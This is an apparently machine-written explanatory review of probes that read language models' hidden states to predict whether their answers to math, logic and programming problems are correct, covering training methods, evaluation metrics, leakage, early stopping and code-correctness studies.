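# Probes that predict whether a language model's own answer is correct

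## What is a correctness probe, and how is its success measured?

A correctness probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a language model's answer is right. Its input is the model's hidden states, the vectors the model computes as it processes text, rather than the text itself. Researchers train such probes mostly on mathematics, logic and programming problems, because they can verify the answers with a reference answer, a checker or a set of tests. Some researchers want a way to flag wrong answers that takes little compute. Others hope to learn what the model represents as true but leaves out of its output.

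GSM8K, a public collection of school mathematics questions, includes a problem in which Adam has 50 points, Betty has 30% more than Adam, Tom has 30 fewer than Betty, and Marta has three times as many as Tom. The question is how many points the class is short of 400, and the answer is 145. Suppose (the rest of the example is invented) that a model reads "30% more" as "30 more". It gives Betty 80 points, Tom 50 and Marta 150, adds up 330, and reports that the class is 70 points short. The later steps are consistent with the misreading, so someone skimming the solution would not notice the mistake. A correctness probe, applied to the model's hidden state at the end of the solution, outputs 0.15 as the probability that 70 is right, and the software around the model can then withhold the answer or request another attempt.

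A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it writes them one at a time. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a new vector for that token, called its hidden state at that layer. Meta's Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. The vector after the last layer determines the probabilities of the next token. Each vector can draw on all earlier tokens, so the one at the end of a solution may carry information about the whole solution. Reasoning models write a long reasoning trace before their final answer, often with several intermediate answers, and a probe can score each of those as well.

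### Building a probe

To build a probe, researchers first collect a mix of right and wrong answers from the model. They have it answer a set of questions with some randomness, often many times per question. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used 30 answers to each. Researchers then label each answer as correct or incorrect. For a word problem, a script compares the final number with the reference answer, and for a program, it runs the tests. Where free text makes such a comparison unreliable, a second language model can judge the answers, as in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025), but its mistakes then end up in the training labels.

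Next, the researcher runs the model over each question and answer and saves the hidden state from one layer at one token, though the best layer and token aren't obvious in advance. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained classifiers on short true and false sentences, and got their best results from the 20th of 32 layers in OPT-6.7b and the 16th in Llama 2 7B. Researchers usually try several layers and keep the best, which is sound only if they compare the layers on data outside the final test. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces models' factual knowledge back to their training data, still uses Azaria and Mitchell's method and picks the layer by its score on a separate development set. Most researchers use the last token. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, consider this a flawed assumption, because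 a statement becomes true or false at the word that completes the claim, and the model may not carry that information forward to the full stop.

Then comes the classifier. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout. The standard choice is logistic regression, which computes

p = σ(θ·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where h is the hidden state, θ a list of weights of the same length, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training searches for the θ and b that minimise

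(1/N) Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ(θ·hᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

over N answers, with yᵢ = +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The first term is small when θ·hᵢ + b has the correct sign and is far from zero. The second penalises large weights, with λ setting how strongly. Some such restraint is necessary because hidden states are so long: given 1,000 answers and 4,096 numbers for each, a linear classifier can generally fit any labels whatever, including random ones. Azaria and Mitchell used a small neural network in place of this formula, but as Azizian and colleagues note, later work got similar performance from logistic regression.

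A linear probe amounts to a direction in the space of hidden states, and an answer scores higher the further its hidden state lies along θ. There are simpler ways to find a direction. The mean-difference direction is

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

the average hidden state of the correct cases minus the average of the incorrect ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, give a reason to prefer it when the aim is to locate a feature and not only to classify. Imagine hidden states with just two numbers. Being correct adds (1, 0) to the state, each extra unit of answer length adds (1, 1), and length varies widely but has nothing to do with correctness. The two averages then differ by (1, 0), the direction of the feature itself. Logistic regression drifts towards (1, −1), along which the effect of length cancels out. That direction separates right from wrong better, and it is the wrong place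 to look for the feature. Marks and Tegmark recover the better classifier when they need it by scoring with θ·Σ⁻¹h, where Σ is the covariance of the hidden states within the two groups.

A principal-component direction is the direction along which a collection of vectors varies most. Finding it requires no labels, but it works as a probe only if correctness is the largest source of variation, and often it isn't. When Marks and Tegmark took hidden states at the last word of a statement instead of the punctuation after it, the leading components sometimes grouped the statements by that word, putting sentences ending in "China" together whether they were true or false. Without labels, the method also does not determine which end of the direction means "correct".

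### Ranking and calibration

The most common measure of a probe is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Accuracy can mislead when the model is usually right. If a model solves 90% of its problems, a rule that calls every answer correct is 90% accurate, but its AUROC is 0.5.

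AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five scores leaves it at 0.83, but a cut-off of 0.5 then rejects every answer, including the correct ones. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed rates of success. For example, about 80% of the answers that a calibrated probe scores at 0.8 are correct. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the predictions into bins, finds the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 or 0), so it reflects both ordering and calibration. Lower is better, and always guessing 0.5 gives 0.25. Halving the five scores above raises their Brier score from 0.17 to 0.29. Even a perfectly calibrated probe can fail to separate correct answers from incorrect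 ones. If a model is right 70% of the time, a probe that outputs 0.7 for every answer is one example.

Azaria and Mitchell encountered this difference when they applied a classifier trained on ready-made sentences to 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written. Using the 28th layer, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 64% at the 0.5 cut-off, apparently because it accepted too many plausible sentences as true. They then set the cut-off on 30% of the sentences, which put it near 0.88, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71% with no change in how the classifier ranked them.

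### Leakage between training and test data

These measures are informative only for questions that were absent from training. Suppose the model has answered a problem ten times, nine times wrongly, and a random split puts eight of the answers in the training set and two in the test set. Hidden states for the same problem are similar because they share the problem's text, so the classifier can learn to associate such states with wrong answers and do well on the two test answers without learning anything about correctness in general. Assigning all of a question's answers to the same set prevents this. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) got 6,259 training examples from 1,000 problems by labelling the intermediate answers in one model's reasoning traces, and tested on separate problems.

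Training a classifier on random labels gives some idea of how much it can memorise. When Azaria and Mitchell assigned the labels "true" and "false" at random, their classifier still reached 62.5% accuracy on its own training data, compared with 86.4% with the real labels. The classifier therefore exploits structure in the real labels, but the 12.5 points above chance with random labels come from memorisation. If training examples leaked into the test set, those points would count as success.

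How much the test data should differ from the training data depends on the claim being made about the probe. Azaria and Mitchell always tested on a topic absent from training, so a classifier tested on cities was trained only on other topics, such as animals and companies. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses the same type of classifier but draws training and test statements at random across topics, which is an easier test. Even when no question appears in both the training and test data, the probe may have learned only how hard each question is.

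### Truth, correctness and self-judgement

Researchers train the same kind of classifier on several different labels, so the resulting probes are easy to confuse. A truth probe predicts whether a statement the model reads is true. One of Marks and Tegmark's examples, "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", is false whichever model reads it. They deliberately exclude answers to questions from their definition of truth, so "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value under it.

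Objective correctness is whether the model's answer matches the reference answer. The 70 in the school problem is wrong because the reference answer is 145. Self-judgement is the model's assessment of its answer when it is shown that answer afterwards and asked whether it is correct. Kadavath and colleagues measured this by giving the model a proposed answer with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and called the probability it assigned to the first option P(True). A model that misread "30% more" while solving the problem may misread it again while checking, and assign 0.8 to "True". This is a conflict case, because the model's self-judgement disagrees with the objective correctness of its answer.

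A model's judgement of its own answer usually matches whether the answer is correct, which makes a probe's success hard to interpret. Kadavath and colleagues found that answers with a P(True), the probability the model assigns to its answer being true, above 0.5 were right substantially more often than answers overall. A probe trained on correctness labels could therefore get a good AUROC by detecting only the model's judgement, and only cases where that judgement is wrong would reveal this. An accurate self-judgement also doesn't show that the model has inspected its own computation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that the mechanism that registers whether a model knows an entity is separate from those that retrieve facts about it.

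Labels create a further mismatch because they record what people know, which may differ from what the model has learned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". This is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training may have no information either way. A probe trained to output "false" here is fitted to the label, regardless of what the model has learned.

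### Does the model use what the probe finds?

A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, and a classifier can use patterns in them that don't affect what the model does next. High accuracy therefore shows only that a classifier can extract information about correctness from the hidden state. Testing whether the model relies on that information requires changing the hidden state and observing the effect on the output.

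Marks and Tegmark did this with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. They prompted it to label statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" TRUE or FALSE, and added a probe's direction to the hidden states of the false ones. On their scale, 0 means the intervention changed nothing, and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones. A logistic regression direction learned from statements about cities had an effect of 0.13, while the mean-difference direction from the same statements had an effect of 0.77. The two probes were about equally accurate at classifying the Spanish statements, so their accuracy gave almost no indication of which direction would have the larger effect.

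An intervention can apparently push a model towards TRUE along a direction that doesn't represent truth. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on text without factual content, in which the last token was either the most likely continuation or the hundredth most likely. These probes classified truth worse than chance on some datasets, but intervening along the mean-difference direction still had an effect of 0.70 on the Spanish statements. Marks and Tegmark suspect this is because truth and probability are strongly correlated in those statements, but they list the result among the questions they could not answer.

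### Origins

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published the first study, in July 2022. Besides testing P(True), they trained models to predict P(IK), for "I know", which is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it has proposed an answer. They added an extra output to the model and trained it on the sampled answers, so its target was in effect the share that were correct. They also adjusted all of the model's weights, so this was not a probe in today's sense, and the training may have created some of the signal it measured. A 52-billion-parameter model trained to predict P(IK) on trivia questions alone had an AUROC of 0.86 on unseen trivia and 0.93 on arithmetic. Its probabilities on arithmetic were poor, however, with a Brier score of 0.19. Adding arithmetic and two other tasks to the training lowered that score to 0.04. On GSM8K, which neither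 version had trained on, the AUROC was 0.62 after training on trivia alone and 0.75 after the wider training.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a truth direction without using labels. They took questions with two possible answers, appended "Yes" to one copy and "No" to the other, and subtracted the average hidden state of the "Yes" group and the "No" group from their members so that the appended word no longer distinguished the copies. They then trained a linear probe to give the two copies probabilities that add up to 1, with the smaller one close to 0. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method chose the right answer 71.2% of the time. The models' own outputs, corrected for a bias towards one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and logistic regression with labels was right 83.7% of the time.

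Those figures are somewhat inflated because, for each test set, Burns and colleagues tried both ends of the direction as "true" and counted the higher accuracy. The conditions may also matter less than they seem to. Without them, the leading principal component of the differences between the paired hidden states got 70.1%, and *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) reports Emmons's observation that the paired construction probably accounts for much of the performance.

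In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell returned to training classifiers on labelled data, using 6,084 sentences on six topics. Their best classifiers averaged 71% accuracy on held-out topics for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B, while prompting OPT-6.7b with a few labelled examples got 54%. However, *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that Levinstein and Herrmann showed the classifier fails on sentences containing a negation, having been trained only on affirmative ones. Marks and Tegmark responded by using simple, unambiguous statements and their negations. They found that truth directions generalized across kinds of statement better in larger models than in smaller ones.

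A correctness probe is trained on the model's own answers, labeled correct or incorrect, without changing the model's weights. Kadavath and colleagues also used the model's own answers, but they retrained the model. The truth probes of Burns, of Azaria and Mitchell, and of Marks and Tegmark learned from text that came from outside the model.

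## Can a probe tell whether an answer to a math or logic problem is right?

A probe usually ranks a reasoning model's right answers above its wrong ones on math problems that resemble the probe's training data. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.84 on three math datasets, but only 0.67 on logic puzzles. These figures come from Zhang and colleagues, who probed the intermediate answers in reasoning traces and used the scores to stop the model early.

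### Intermediate answers in reasoning traces

Zhang and colleagues collected traces from six open-weight reasoning models. Five are Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by fine-tuning them on text that R1 had written. The sixth, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Each model worked on up to 1,000 training problems from each of four collections: GSM8K; MATH, which contains school competition problems; AIME, a much harder American competition; and KnowLogic, which contains synthetic multiple-choice logic puzzles.

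To find the intermediate answers, Zhang and colleagues split each trace into paragraphs and started a new chunk at every paragraph that contained one of seven expressions, such as "wait", "double-check", "alternatively" and "to confirm". They gave the chunks and the reference answer to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, which extracted any result each chunk reached and marked it right or wrong. They then merged each chunk without a result into the nearest chunk that had one.

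Suppose the model in the school problem about Adam's class reaches 70, then writes "Wait, 30% more than 50 is 65" and continues to 145. This trace has two chunks, the first ending in a wrong answer and the second in a right one, so one problem gives two training examples. The probe's input is the hidden state from the last layer at the last token of each chunk.

The classifier is a small neural network with two layers,

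p = σ(W₂·ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Right and wrong answers are rarely equally common. In the training data for GSM8K, 84% of the 70-billion-parameter model's intermediate answers were right. The training loss therefore weights them differently:

−(1/N) Σ [wα·yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)].

Here yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, w is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones, and α is a correction that Zhang and colleagues tuned. For each of the 24 pairs of model and dataset, they compared 216 combinations of settings on a held-out fifth of the training data and chose the smallest classifier among the ten most accurate. In 15 of the 24 cases, the chosen classifier had no middle layer, which makes it a linear probe, so a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers could capture most of what the probes found.

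### Accuracy and calibration

On new problems from the collection it was trained on, the probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B had an AUROC of 0.82 for GSM8K, 0.84 for MATH, 0.80 for AIME and 0.67 for KnowLogic. Probes for larger models generally did better, and the one for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B exceeded 0.9 on AIME. The AIME tests used only 25 to 30 problems per model, with several intermediate answers each. These scores pool answers to different questions, so differences in question difficulty may account for part of them.

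Zhang and colleagues describe the AUROCs as above 0.7 throughout, but one, on KnowLogic, is 0.67. They also describe the calibration errors as below 0.1, which is true in 18 of the 24 cases, but the error reaches 0.13 for QwQ-32B on MATH and for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME, and 0.14 for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on AIME.

The probes' accuracy should be compared with that of a constant guess. The probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B was 85% accurate on AIME, but its precision and recall imply that only about 12% of the model's intermediate answers there were right, so calling every answer wrong would have been about 88% accurate. Of the answers the probe accepted, 37% were right. On KnowLogic, the same model's probe was 62% accurate, against roughly 55% for calling every answer wrong. The probe for QwQ-32B on GSM8K accepted 99% of the right answers but also nearly all of the wrong ones. The probe for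 the 70-billion-parameter model did much better on GSM8K, with a Brier score of 0.07. Always predicting the share of right answers in its training data would score about 0.13 if that share held in the test set.

### Transfer between math and logic

Zhang and colleagues also applied each probe to the other collections without retraining it. The table gives the AUROC for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with the calibration error in brackets.

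| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

Probes trained on GSM8K or MATH work almost as well on the other dataset. On AIME, the two probes still rank answers fairly well, at 0.69 and 0.76, but their probabilities are far off. This is probably in part because the model succeeds less often on AIME. Over 70% of its intermediate answers in the GSM8K and MATH training data were right, compared with about 12% on the AIME test. A user who set a cut-off on GSM8K or MATH would therefore accept far too many wrong answers on AIME.

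Transfer between math and logic is uneven. The GSM8K probe scores 0.56 on KnowLogic, close to chance, whereas the KnowLogic probe scores 0.74 to 0.81 on the three math collections, higher than on KnowLogic itself. One possible explanation is that KnowLogic answers are harder to judge from this model's hidden states with any probe. The KnowLogic probe's calibration errors on math, 0.17 to 0.31, are too large for its probabilities to be used there without recalibration.

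Results for the other five models are less regular. For QwQ-32B, the MATH probe scored 0.55 on GSM8K and 0.76 on KnowLogic, even though GSM8K is more similar to MATH. Zhang and colleagues list each transfer score beside a within-collection score, but they printed the 8-billion-parameter model's within-collection scores for every model, apparently by mistake. The gains and losses they report for those five models are therefore unreliable, but the transfer scores are still usable.

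### Does reasoning training strengthen the signal?

To test whether the signal depends on training with long reasoning traces, Zhang and colleagues used MATH to compare R1-Distill-Llama-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of the same size and family that writes short solutions. Each short solution contains only one answer, so the researchers also scored the reasoning model's probe on final answers alone. In both comparisons, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was much worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones and had a higher calibration error. Zhang and colleagues suggest that supervised training on long reasoning may improve a model's ability to verify its own answers, but say the origins of this ability remain unclear.

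The comparison leaves other explanations open. The reasoning model supplied at least six times as many training examples, because each of its traces contains several answers, and probes benefit from more examples. Reasoning traces also contain written checks. If the model recomputes a result and gets the same number, the hidden state at the end may reflect that agreement, which a reader could also see in the text. The comparison covers only one pair of models on one dataset.

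The type of reasoning training made no consistent difference to the probes' Brier scores. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was trained on R1's traces and QwQ-32B with reinforcement learning, and the two have the same number of parameters. The probe for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had a lower Brier score on the three math collections (0.08 against 0.13 on GSM8K, 0.09 against 0.10 on MATH, 0.10 against 0.13 on AIME), and the probe for QwQ-32B had a lower score on KnowLogic (0.15 against 0.19). The two models made different numbers of mistakes, so these gaps do not isolate the effect of training.

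### Looking ahead within a chunk

A probe can also predict whether the model's next intermediate answer will be right before the model has written it. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on R1-Distill-Llama-8B's hidden states as it solved MATH problems. They took the hidden state at the end of each paragraph in a chunk of reasoning and predicted whether the intermediate answer at the end of that chunk would be right. Accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through the chunk, 69% halfway, 74% at the 95% mark and 79% at the end. Most of the improvement came in the first and last tenths of the chunk.

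Zhang and colleagues interpret the early figures as a significant signal, but roughly 70% of this model's test answers on MATH were right, so calling every answer correct would do about as well as the probe does halfway through. AUROC also rises towards the end of the chunk, but calibration error is lowest, at 0.03, around the 60% mark. The question of difficulty is more pressing for predictions made before the model starts to reason.

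### Stopping the model early

Reasoning models often keep checking after they have reached a right answer. Zhang and colleagues used the probe to stop this extra checking. For each MATH test problem, they took the first intermediate answer from R1-Distill-Llama-8B that scored above a threshold as the final answer. Without early stopping, the model got 88.6% of the problems right. With a threshold of 0.9, it was equally accurate and wrote 19% fewer tokens. The 24% reduction in tokens that they emphasise came from a threshold of 0.85, which lowered accuracy to 88.2%, or about two fewer right answers in 500 problems.

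Zhang and colleagues compared this with stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers. For about the same number of tokens, the fixed rule was right on roughly 82.5% of problems and the probe, at a threshold of 0.8, on 87.4%. So the probe's scores help identify which problems the model has already solved. They conclude that reasoning models encode correctness but fail to use it efficiently. The savings show that many tokens were unnecessary, but not that the model could have acted on the same information, because the probe learned which patterns to look for from thousands of labelled answers.

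Later comparisons with other stopping rules are less favourable to hidden-state probes. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) tested a linear probe on one layer of one model. On 500 MATH problems, the probe saved 14.1% of the tokens, about the same as a fixed budget (13.7%), while a rule learned from provisional answers that the model was made to give saved 25.2%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, the probe saved 18.9% and the fixed budget 31.1%. However, asking for provisional answers can force the system to process the reasoning again. When the comparison counted this reprocessing at a quarter of the normal rate, the answer-based rule saved nothing on MATH, while the probe still saved 9.5%.

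*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared stopping methods on five newer models with roughly 4 to 20 billion parameters. Two of the methods, Thought Calibration and TERMINATOR, train a module on hidden states. On math and science questions, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b was 82.4% accurate with its full reasoning, 66.1% when Thought Calibration stopped it, 45.0% when TERMINATOR did, and 38.1% with no reasoning. Both methods were trained only on math problems, so poor transfer to science questions may account for part of the loss. The comparison did not include Zhang and colleagues' probe, which has a somewhat different target. That probe judges an answer the model has just written, whereas these methods learn whether the model could answer correctly if it stopped at that point.

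Nguyen and colleagues also found that correct answers can turn into wrong ones as reasoning continues, more often than random variation in the model's output explains. Stopping at the right moment could therefore raise accuracy as well as save tokens. As an upper reference, they used a rule that had access to the correct answers and chose the shortest reasoning budget that worked for each question. With this rule, gpt-oss-20b reached 89.4% accuracy. Some of that gain is luck, because the rule gets several attempts at each question.

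The scores can also be used to choose among complete solutions. *HSRM* (2026) trains a verifier with 2 million parameters on the hidden states at the ends of reasoning steps to rank several candidate solutions to the same problem. Most recent verifiers for mathematics are themselves language models and need far more computation to run.

### Errors in simple addition

A long solution can go wrong in many places, so it is hard to tell what a correctness probe has detected. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, chose a task with a single step. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model without reasoning training, sums of three-digit numbers with a total below 1,000, such as 327 + 471. The probes read the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the model writes the result. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, so the probes predicted only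 the hundreds digit. This covers almost all of the mistakes, because the hundreds digit was wrong in all but one of the 3,329 sums that the model got wrong, out of 319,972 (about 1%).

From the rare errors and many correct sums, they built a set of 800 examples in which right and wrong outputs were about equally common, and held out 30% for testing. One group of probes learned to predict the digit that the model was about to write, and a second group learned the digit of the true sum, using the same hidden states. They tried several shapes of probe. A linear regression that outputs one number failed at both tasks. Logistic regression with a separate set of weights for each digit succeeded, and so did a small neural network and a circular probe, which projects the hidden state h onto a plane and reads the digit off the angle, as on a clock face with ten hours:

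θ = atan2(w₁·h, w₂·h), digit = 10θ/2π.

In the last few of the model's 26 layers, these probes predicted the model's output with about 92% accuracy and the correct digit with over 90% accuracy.

The 90% accuracy for the true digit is surprising because the model wrote the wrong digit in about half of the examples. A probe that could detect only the digit the model was about to write would be right about half the time. To reach 90% overall, a probe must recover the true digit in at least 80% of the sums that the model gets wrong. In a hypothetical example, 358 + 467, the hundreds digits add up to 7, and the carry from the tens makes the correct digit 8. The hidden state might contain evidence for both digits. The model's final step might then produce a 7, while a probe trained on the true sums would weigh the evidence differently and output 8. In that case, decoding the correct sum would show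 that the hidden state contains enough information to determine it, but not that the model has the answer 825 stored somewhere and withholds it.

A probe with enough capacity might also do the addition itself, since both numbers appear in the prompt. Sun and colleagues checked this by training small neural networks on layer 5 to recover the digits of the two numbers, with accuracies between 88% and 100%. If the probes for the true sum were adding, they should also succeed at layer 5, where the digits are already available, but they succeeded only in the late layers.

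This is good evidence that the probe does not add the numbers from scratch, but it may still finish the sum from partial results. The late layers may contain the sum of the hundreds digits and a noisy indication of the carry, for example, which a probe could combine more accurately than the model does. Sun and colleagues favour this kind of interpretation and say that their evidence does not establish that the model has a clean representation of the correct answer.

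Work on longer calculations supports the view that probes depend on computation the model has already done. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave nine models chains of small equations, such as A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3, and trained linear probes to recover the value of each variable at every token. The training and test sets shared no equations. With Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe before the model began its written solution recovered A only 18% of the time, although the model had already been given the full problem. During the solution, this rose to 97%. When Llama 3.2 3B made mistakes, the right value had often been decodable at an earlier step, and Kudo and colleagues could not identify why it was then lost.

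### From the true sum to an error detector

If one probe predicts the model's digit and another the true digit, a disagreement between them is a sign of error. Sun and colleagues built detectors this way, and also trained a single small network to predict directly whether the output was right. Most were over 90% accurate in the late layers, and some came close to 95%, compared with 50% for a constant guess. So a model's errors can be detected from its hidden states even if it has had no reasoning training, at least in one-step sums. The results were similar for subtraction, for numbers of up to five digits and for Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft.

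The balanced test set makes the detectors look more useful than they would be in practice, because Gemma 2 gets only about 1% of these sums wrong. A detector that judged 95% of the right sums and 95% of the wrong ones correctly would flag about 99 of the 104 errors in 10,000 sums, but also about 495 correct results. Only one in six flagged sums would be wrong.

Sun and colleagues then used GSM8K word problems that require only addition. They replaced the numbers with new three-digit ones and told the model to write each step as an equation. Detectors trained only on bare sums had an accuracy of about 85% on the steps of these solutions, nearly the same as that of detectors trained on the word problems.

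The transferred detectors provide the stronger evidence because they could not learn to rely on a step's position in the solution. The researchers took the first equation from each solution without errors and the first wrong equation, which may come later, from each solution with errors. A detector trained on these steps could learn to recognise late steps instead of errors, whereas the transferred detectors were trained on isolated sums. The best transferred detector fell to 72% when the model wrote its steps in ordinary prose instead of fixed equations.

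Detecting errors has been easier than repairing them. Sun and colleagues used a detector to flag suspicious steps in the word problems, then prompted the model to redo them. The detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones, and the best prompts fixed 21 of the wrong steps without breaking any correct ones. Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, got a similar result with longer reasoning. They prompted models to ask questions about their own partial solutions, used a probe to decide when a solution was likely to fail, and added an answer to the question. The probe's predictions matched the eventual success rates reasonably well, but the interventions were as likely to make a correct solution wrong as to fix a wrong one.

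### The largest models tested

The largest model with a published probe for whether its answers to math or logic problems are right appears to be R1-Distill-Llama-70B, in a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues. Later studies use newer but smaller models. Luo and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and Olmo-3-7B-Think. The Brier score improved from 0.157 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.121 for the largest, which fits Zhang and colleagues' impression that size helps. But larger models are also right more often, and a Brier score tends to fall when the outcome is more predictable, even if the probe is no better. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) extends correctness probes to gpt-oss-20b, but its probes use hidden states from before the model starts its answer.

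The evidence for much larger models is indirect. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and on gpt-oss-120b. The probes were trained to predict which of four options the model would finally choose on exams of general knowledge and graduate-level science, not whether that choice was right. Linear probes on single tokens performed close to chance. The probes that worked combine hidden states from the whole trace so far, weighting some tokens more than others. Zhang and colleagues may have succeeded with linear probes because they always read the token at the end of an intermediate answer, whereas Boppana and colleagues tested every point in the trace.

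The confidence of these probes is nevertheless related to correctness. On DeepSeek-R1, Boppana and colleagues stopped the reasoning as soon as a probe gave one option at least 95% probability, and took that option as the answer. On the general-knowledge exam, this kept 97% of the model's original accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. On the science exam, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy and halved the tokens. A probe on a model of this size can therefore indicate when a multiple-choice answer is settled and probably right, but whether it can tell right from wrong results in a long mathematical solution remains untested.

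## Can a probe tell whether a program will pass its tests?

Probes predict better than chance whether a short program will pass its tests, though often not by much, and in some experiments they may be detecting who wrote the program instead. A program counts as correct when it passes every test written for its task. The tests check only some inputs (HumanEval, a collection of 164 Python problems, has about eight tests per problem), so some faulty programs count as correct.

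Researchers have used two set-ups. In one, the probe takes as input the hidden states the model computes while writing a program. In the other, the model receives a finished program, often by another author, and the probe takes as input the hidden state after the model has processed it. A model computes the same hidden states for the same tokens whether it generated them or received them in a prompt, so the set-ups differ only in the text. But a program by another author can differ in style from the model's own, and a probe can exploit that difference.

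### Programs the model writes itself

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations*, built a probe called OPENIA for five open-weight models specialised for code. The models are two DeepSeek Coder models, two Code Llama models and Magicoder, with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. Each model wrote ten programs for every task in HumanEval and MBPP, which contain short, self-contained problems, and in DevEval, which consists of 1,825 functions to complete inside existing software projects. The probe is a small neural network with two hidden layers. For the main results, its input was the code model's last-layer hidden state at the last token of the response.

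When training and test tasks came from the same collection of short problems, OPENIA was 73% to 79% accurate. When Bui and colleagues trained it on MBPP and tested it on HumanEval, accuracy fell to between 56% and 69%. They attribute part of the drop to differences in how the two collections' prompts are worded. In a preliminary experiment, training on a mixture of prompts raised accuracy from 68% to 72%.

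The best layer for reading the hidden states depended on the model. For short problems, OPENIA did best with layer 28 of Magicoder, layer 16 of Code Llama 7B and layer 20 of DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, which all have 32 layers. In the last layer, the final token of the code gave better results than the final token of the whole response, which often ends with an explanation in English.

A second probe from the same group learns where to look. Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*, call it AUTOPROBE. It takes hidden states from layers at regular intervals and from four tokens, the first and last of the response and the first and last of the code. Each hidden state hᵢ gets a weight

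αᵢ = exp(w·hᵢ + b) / Σⱼ exp(w·hⱼ + b),

and the probe combines the weighted states αᵢhᵢ into one vector for the classifier. Training sets w and b together with the classifier, so the weights grow where the hidden states help to predict correctness. On MBPP programs by CodeGemma 7B, the weighting raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.69 to 0.76. Using every token instead of the four lowered it. "Model-agnostic" means that the same procedure suits different models, and the main results come from a separate probe for each one.

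One MBPP task is to write a function that checks whether a number is the difference of two squares. Code Llama 7B, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and Magicoder all wrote almost the same wrong function, which checks for a sum of two squares and so returns False for 15, although 15 is 16 − 1. OPENIA classified Code Llama's function as incorrect and the other two as correct. Vu and colleagues attribute this difference to the last token of each response, which was "correctly" for Code Llama and "False" for the others. AUTOPROBE classified all three functions as incorrect.

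The table gives the accuracy of both probes on HumanEval after training on MBPP. The constant guess assigns every program the more common result, and its accuracy is calculated from the published counts of passing and failing programs.

| Model | Programs that pass | Constant guess | OPENIA | AUTOPROBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 53% | 53% | 66% | 63% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 79% | 79% | 65% | 71% |
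| Code Llama 7B | 39% | 61% | 69% | 68% |
| Code Llama 13B | 41% | 59% | 64% | 68% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 44% | 56% | 61% | 65% |
| Magicoder 7B | 73% | 73% | 56% | 69% |

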